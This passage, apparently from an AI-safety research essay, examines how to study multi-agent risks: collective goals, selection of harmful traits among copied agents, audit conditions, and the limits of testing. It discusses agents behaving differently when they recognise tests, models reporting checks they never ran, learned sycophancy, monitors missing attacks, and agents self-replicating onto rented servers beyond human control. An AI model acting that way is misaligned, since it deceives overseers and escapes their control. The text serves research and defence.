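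If the new group rebuilds the database, it may have a collective goal, or each agent may simply find the database useful. Researchers could check by giving the same jobs to agents that work separately. If these agents rebuild the database just as often, their individual aims explain the result. If they almost never do, the explanation must involve how the agents interact.

Copies of one model may also restore the same outcome without any common purpose, because they share habits. Anthropic's agents, for example, independently picked the same name. Researchers could reduce this problem by using replacements that run on a different model. If the outcome still returns, something outside the individual model, such as the division of roles, must be preserving it.

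Changing the environment would help show whether a group of AI agents is pursuing a goal or following a routine. Researchers could block the usual way of creating a database but leave another way to keep the same records. A group that repeats the old steps and fails is following a routine. If the group finds the other way, it is adapting its actions to their consequences, which is how Kenton and colleagues identify an agent.

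If the outcome disappeared when the original members left, or if separate agents restored it equally often, that would count against a collective goal. Vaid's experiments came close to the first result, since little of the cheating persisted when fresh agents took over. One such result would not rule out collective goals in other groups. Repeated results in groups that had worked together for a long time would be stronger evidence, because those groups would have had the best chance to develop a collective goal.

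### Do people copy harmful agents more often?

Public collections of models already provide some of the data on variation, copying fidelity and popularity that the Price equation requires.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They used developers' records to build family trees linking each modified model to the one it came from. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 links between a parent and its descendant, and the task changed in 23% of the links they examined for task. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, which is evidence of heredity.

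However, two models derived from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent, which is the opposite of what random copying errors would produce. Developers apparently tend to change models in the same directions, for example by narrowing a multilingual model to English. This supports Boudry and Friederich's point that people direct much of the change in AI.

Model documentation is an example of why selection should be separated from changes during copying. A parent model's description was about twice as long as its descendant's, so documentation gets shorter over the generations. This change happens between parent and descendant, so it belongs in the copying term of the Price equation. Selection would contribute to this trend only if models with shorter descriptions also had more descendants.

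Laufer and colleagues' family trees record how many descendants each model has, but their data on traits come from labels and documents. Researchers would also need to test how the models behave. Suppose 10% of a tested sample report checks they never ran, and these models have three descendants each on average, while the others have two. If every descendant keeps its parent's behaviour, the share of models with this fault rises from 10% to 14% in one generation. If developers remove the fault from half of the faulty models' descendants, the share falls to 7%, even though faulty models have more descendants on average.

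Unfaithful copying can undo the effects of selection, so copying fidelity is as important as popularity. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* presents a related model in which fitness is guaranteed to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

Agents can also inherit traits through text files, which people can copy exactly. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents on a user's own computer. Its public library held over 5,700 skills, and each agent can have a stored memory and a file that defines its personality. These files provide variation and a possible means of heredity. To measure selection, researchers would also need to know which files users copy, and whether files that encourage harmful behaviour spread faster than comparable files that do not.

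Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that researchers can estimate the selection term of the equation for a language model in training. They treat the model's possible answers as a population in which an answer in effect leaves more copies when training makes it more likely. Suppose 20% of a model's answers follow a user's wrong suggestion, and one training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2, or 0.04, so their share rises to 24%.

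In the main experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice sums that came with a suggested answer. Training rewarded only correct answers, but when the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow them. In later tests, it followed almost every wrong suggestion. The covariance closely accounted for this change as it happened.

That match is partly guaranteed, because the Price equation is true by definition. The useful result is that a limited sample of answers was enough to estimate the equation's terms. The method needs the model from both before and after a training step, so it can detect selection that is already happening but can't forecast it. Similarly, researchers could measure the covariance in deployed agents after one round of copying, while a harmful trait was still rare, but not before any copying had occurred.

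Selection would become a less plausible danger if people copied harmful agents less often than others, or if the harmful traits seldom survived copying.

### Thresholds for evolvability

In a July 2026 letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh proposed turning the debate about evolvable AI into an audit of five properties of the whole system, including the software around the model. They argue that current rules focus on what a model can do and how people intend to use it, and so can miss when a system becomes a population of lasting agents that change and compete.

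| Property | Examples |
|---|---|
| Replication | An agent starts new instances of itself |
| Heredity | Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next |
| Variation | Agents rewrite, fine-tune or merge parts of themselves |
| Selection | Benchmarks, user engagement, sales or evasion of controls determine which versions survive |
| Access | Agents can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures |

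Rana and Singh propose explicit conditions for releasing an agent. The agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would have to sign each variant, be able to revoke it, and run it in an isolated environment. Independent logs would record risky uses of tools, and tests with criteria set in advance would check whether the agent still allowed people to shut it down in unfamiliar situations.

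These conditions are clearer than a general distinction between breeders and ecosystems, but most are yes-or-no tests. The letter contains no data and sets no numerical limits on copying fidelity or selection strength. The Price equation suggests a threshold. A rare trait spreads if its copying advantage, multiplied by the share of copies that keep it, is greater than 1. In the example of the false reports, the advantage is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5, so the fault spreads if all copies keep it (1.5 × 1 = 1.5) but declines if only half do (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

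Auditors could calculate this figure only if they knew which agents descended from which. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of this descent, covering prompts, memories, tools, merged models and deployment settings. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle and would act without waiting for such figures. The records would still help regulators judge whether their measures were working.

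### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose a harmful event has the same small probability, p, in each of n independent trials. The probability of seeing no events is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so if no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3/n.

After 20,000 trials without an event, the upper limit on the event rate is 0.015%, which allows up to 150,000 events in a billion interactions. The true number may be zero, but the trials cannot rule out the higher figure. Lowering the limit to one event in a billion interactions would take about three billion trials without an event.

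Not observing a harm is much stronger evidence against it when theory predicts that the harm will be common than when theory predicts that it will be rare. If agents crashed in 47% of games, the chance of 20 games in a row without a crash would be about three in a million. A short experiment can therefore refute the claim that conflict is the normal result, but not the claim that it is rare and catastrophic.

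The 3/n limit also assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue of trials of AI agents. Suppose researchers run ten models 2,000 times each, and each model either always shows the behaviour or never does. If the behaviour never appears, the 20,000 trials provide only ten observations, one per model. The 95% upper limit on the share of such models that show the behaviour is then 26%, rather than the 0.015% that 3/n gives for 20,000 independent trials.

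Pilgrim and colleagues accounted for this problem in their arithmetic markets. Each condition produced 5,000 results, one per agent per round, but agents within a run shared ancestors and became highly similar. The researchers therefore based their statistical tests on the ten runs, not the 5,000 results.

Deployed agents can be linked in less obvious ways, such as through a shared instruction file. *Form Without Function* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents running on OpenClaw that join Moltbook download an instruction file from its server every 30 minutes and follow it step by step. A million interactions without incident under one version of the file would be little evidence of how the agents would behave under the next, which could change the behaviour of all of them within half an hour.

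The absence of observed events is also weaker evidence if monitors could have missed them. If monitors catch one harmful event in ten, 20,000 trials with no detected events provide only as much assurance as 2,000 with perfect monitoring, and the upper limit on the event rate rises to 0.15%. The attack on Hugging Face shows that this is a practical problem, since OpenAI cleared the agents' message board without detecting it.

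### From tests to the world

Results from even a well-designed test may not hold in deployment, because higher stakes can change what agents do. In the symmetric equilibrium of the game of Chicken with commitments, drivers crash 47% of the time when a crash scores 0. If a crash scored −8, they would commit only 12% of the time and crash in about 2% of games. An experiment with trivial stakes might therefore overestimate how often agents would end up in conflict when the stakes are high.

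Real agents may not respond to stakes in this way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes both ordinary Chicken and a version with a larger penalty for collision, so researchers can check whether models respond to the difference. But because both penalties are only numbers in a game, a model's response to them may not predict how cautious it would be with its principal's money.

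Scale is harder to reproduce. In preliminary tests of his guessing game, Riedl ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 agents. Each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for 15 agents were about 37% of the odds for three. A trend over such a small range is weak evidence about groups of thousands, which may divide into teams or find other ways to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues add that it is difficult to build test environments realistic enough for the findings to carry over.

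An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Suppose it would make a reckless commitment in 1% of real negotiations, but it recognises 90% of tests and never makes one in those. The measured rate will be about 0.1%, and running more tests will not bring it closer to 1%. An agent can behave differently in tests without intending to deceive, as the self-copying programs in Avida did.

Hammond and colleagues suggest tests in which an agent has reason to think that nobody is monitoring it. Such tests help only while agents cannot tell them from ordinary work. Evaluators can also compare test results with records of deployed agents' behaviour. If a behaviour is common in deployment but never appears in the tests, the tests are unreliable for that behaviour, and perhaps for related ones that are too rare to appear in the records.

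Records of interactions between agents may belong to several companies. Hammond and colleagues warn that measures of emergent behaviour may depend on information that outsiders and other AI providers cannot obtain. If three companies each ran a third of all agents, and the agents met at random in pairs, each company would have records of both sides for only one interaction in nine. Two-thirds of all interactions would involve two companies, and no single company would have records of both sides of those.

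This gap affects all three risks. Two companies' records might each show a firm commitment without revealing that the commitments are incompatible. Agents from several companies that form a group might look unrelated. A harmful skill that spread from one company's agents to another's would seem to have no source. Permanent identifiers for agents, which Hammond and colleagues recommend for detecting suspicious patterns, would let investigators match records across companies, but only if the companies agreed to share those records.

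### What small, harmless cases could reveal

Researchers could study part of each risk without endangering anyone, much as economists studied collusion with simulated sellers. Other parts have no harmless version.

| Risk | Observable in small, harmless cases | Hard to observe before serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment races | When agents commit, whether they refuse free information, and how often their demands clash | Whether agents would keep a commitment when keeping it meant catastrophe |
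| Collective agency | Whether a group restores a trivial outcome after its members change | Whether a large, capable group would resist people who tried to stop it |
| Selection | Variation, copying fidelity and the spread of mild faults | What evolves after people lose control of copying |

Most of the mechanism behind commitment races can be observed in small-stakes experiments. Two agents that commit themselves to incompatible shares of $10 make the same mistake as two agents that commit to incompatible shares of something vital. The main uncertainty is whether agents would be more careful with more at stake. Experiments that gradually raise the stakes could reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it.

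Collective agency is harder to study on a small scale. A small group of agents that restores a trivial outcome shows that a collective goal is possible, but a dangerous group would also need capability and persistence, which a small group may lack. A negative result in small groups is equally hard to interpret, because collective agency might appear only in larger ones.

The early stages of selection are the easiest to observe, since people already copy and modify agents in public. The last stage, in which agents copy themselves without human control, is the hardest, because releasing such agents to see what evolves would create the danger being studied. Researchers can run such populations on isolated computers, as Ray did with Tierra, but the agents would not face real users, defenders or markets there.

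Auditors can test the steps that would have to come before a risk occurs. For example, they can use a simulated cloud service with no internet connection to find out whether an agent can rent a server, install a working copy of itself and keep that copy running.
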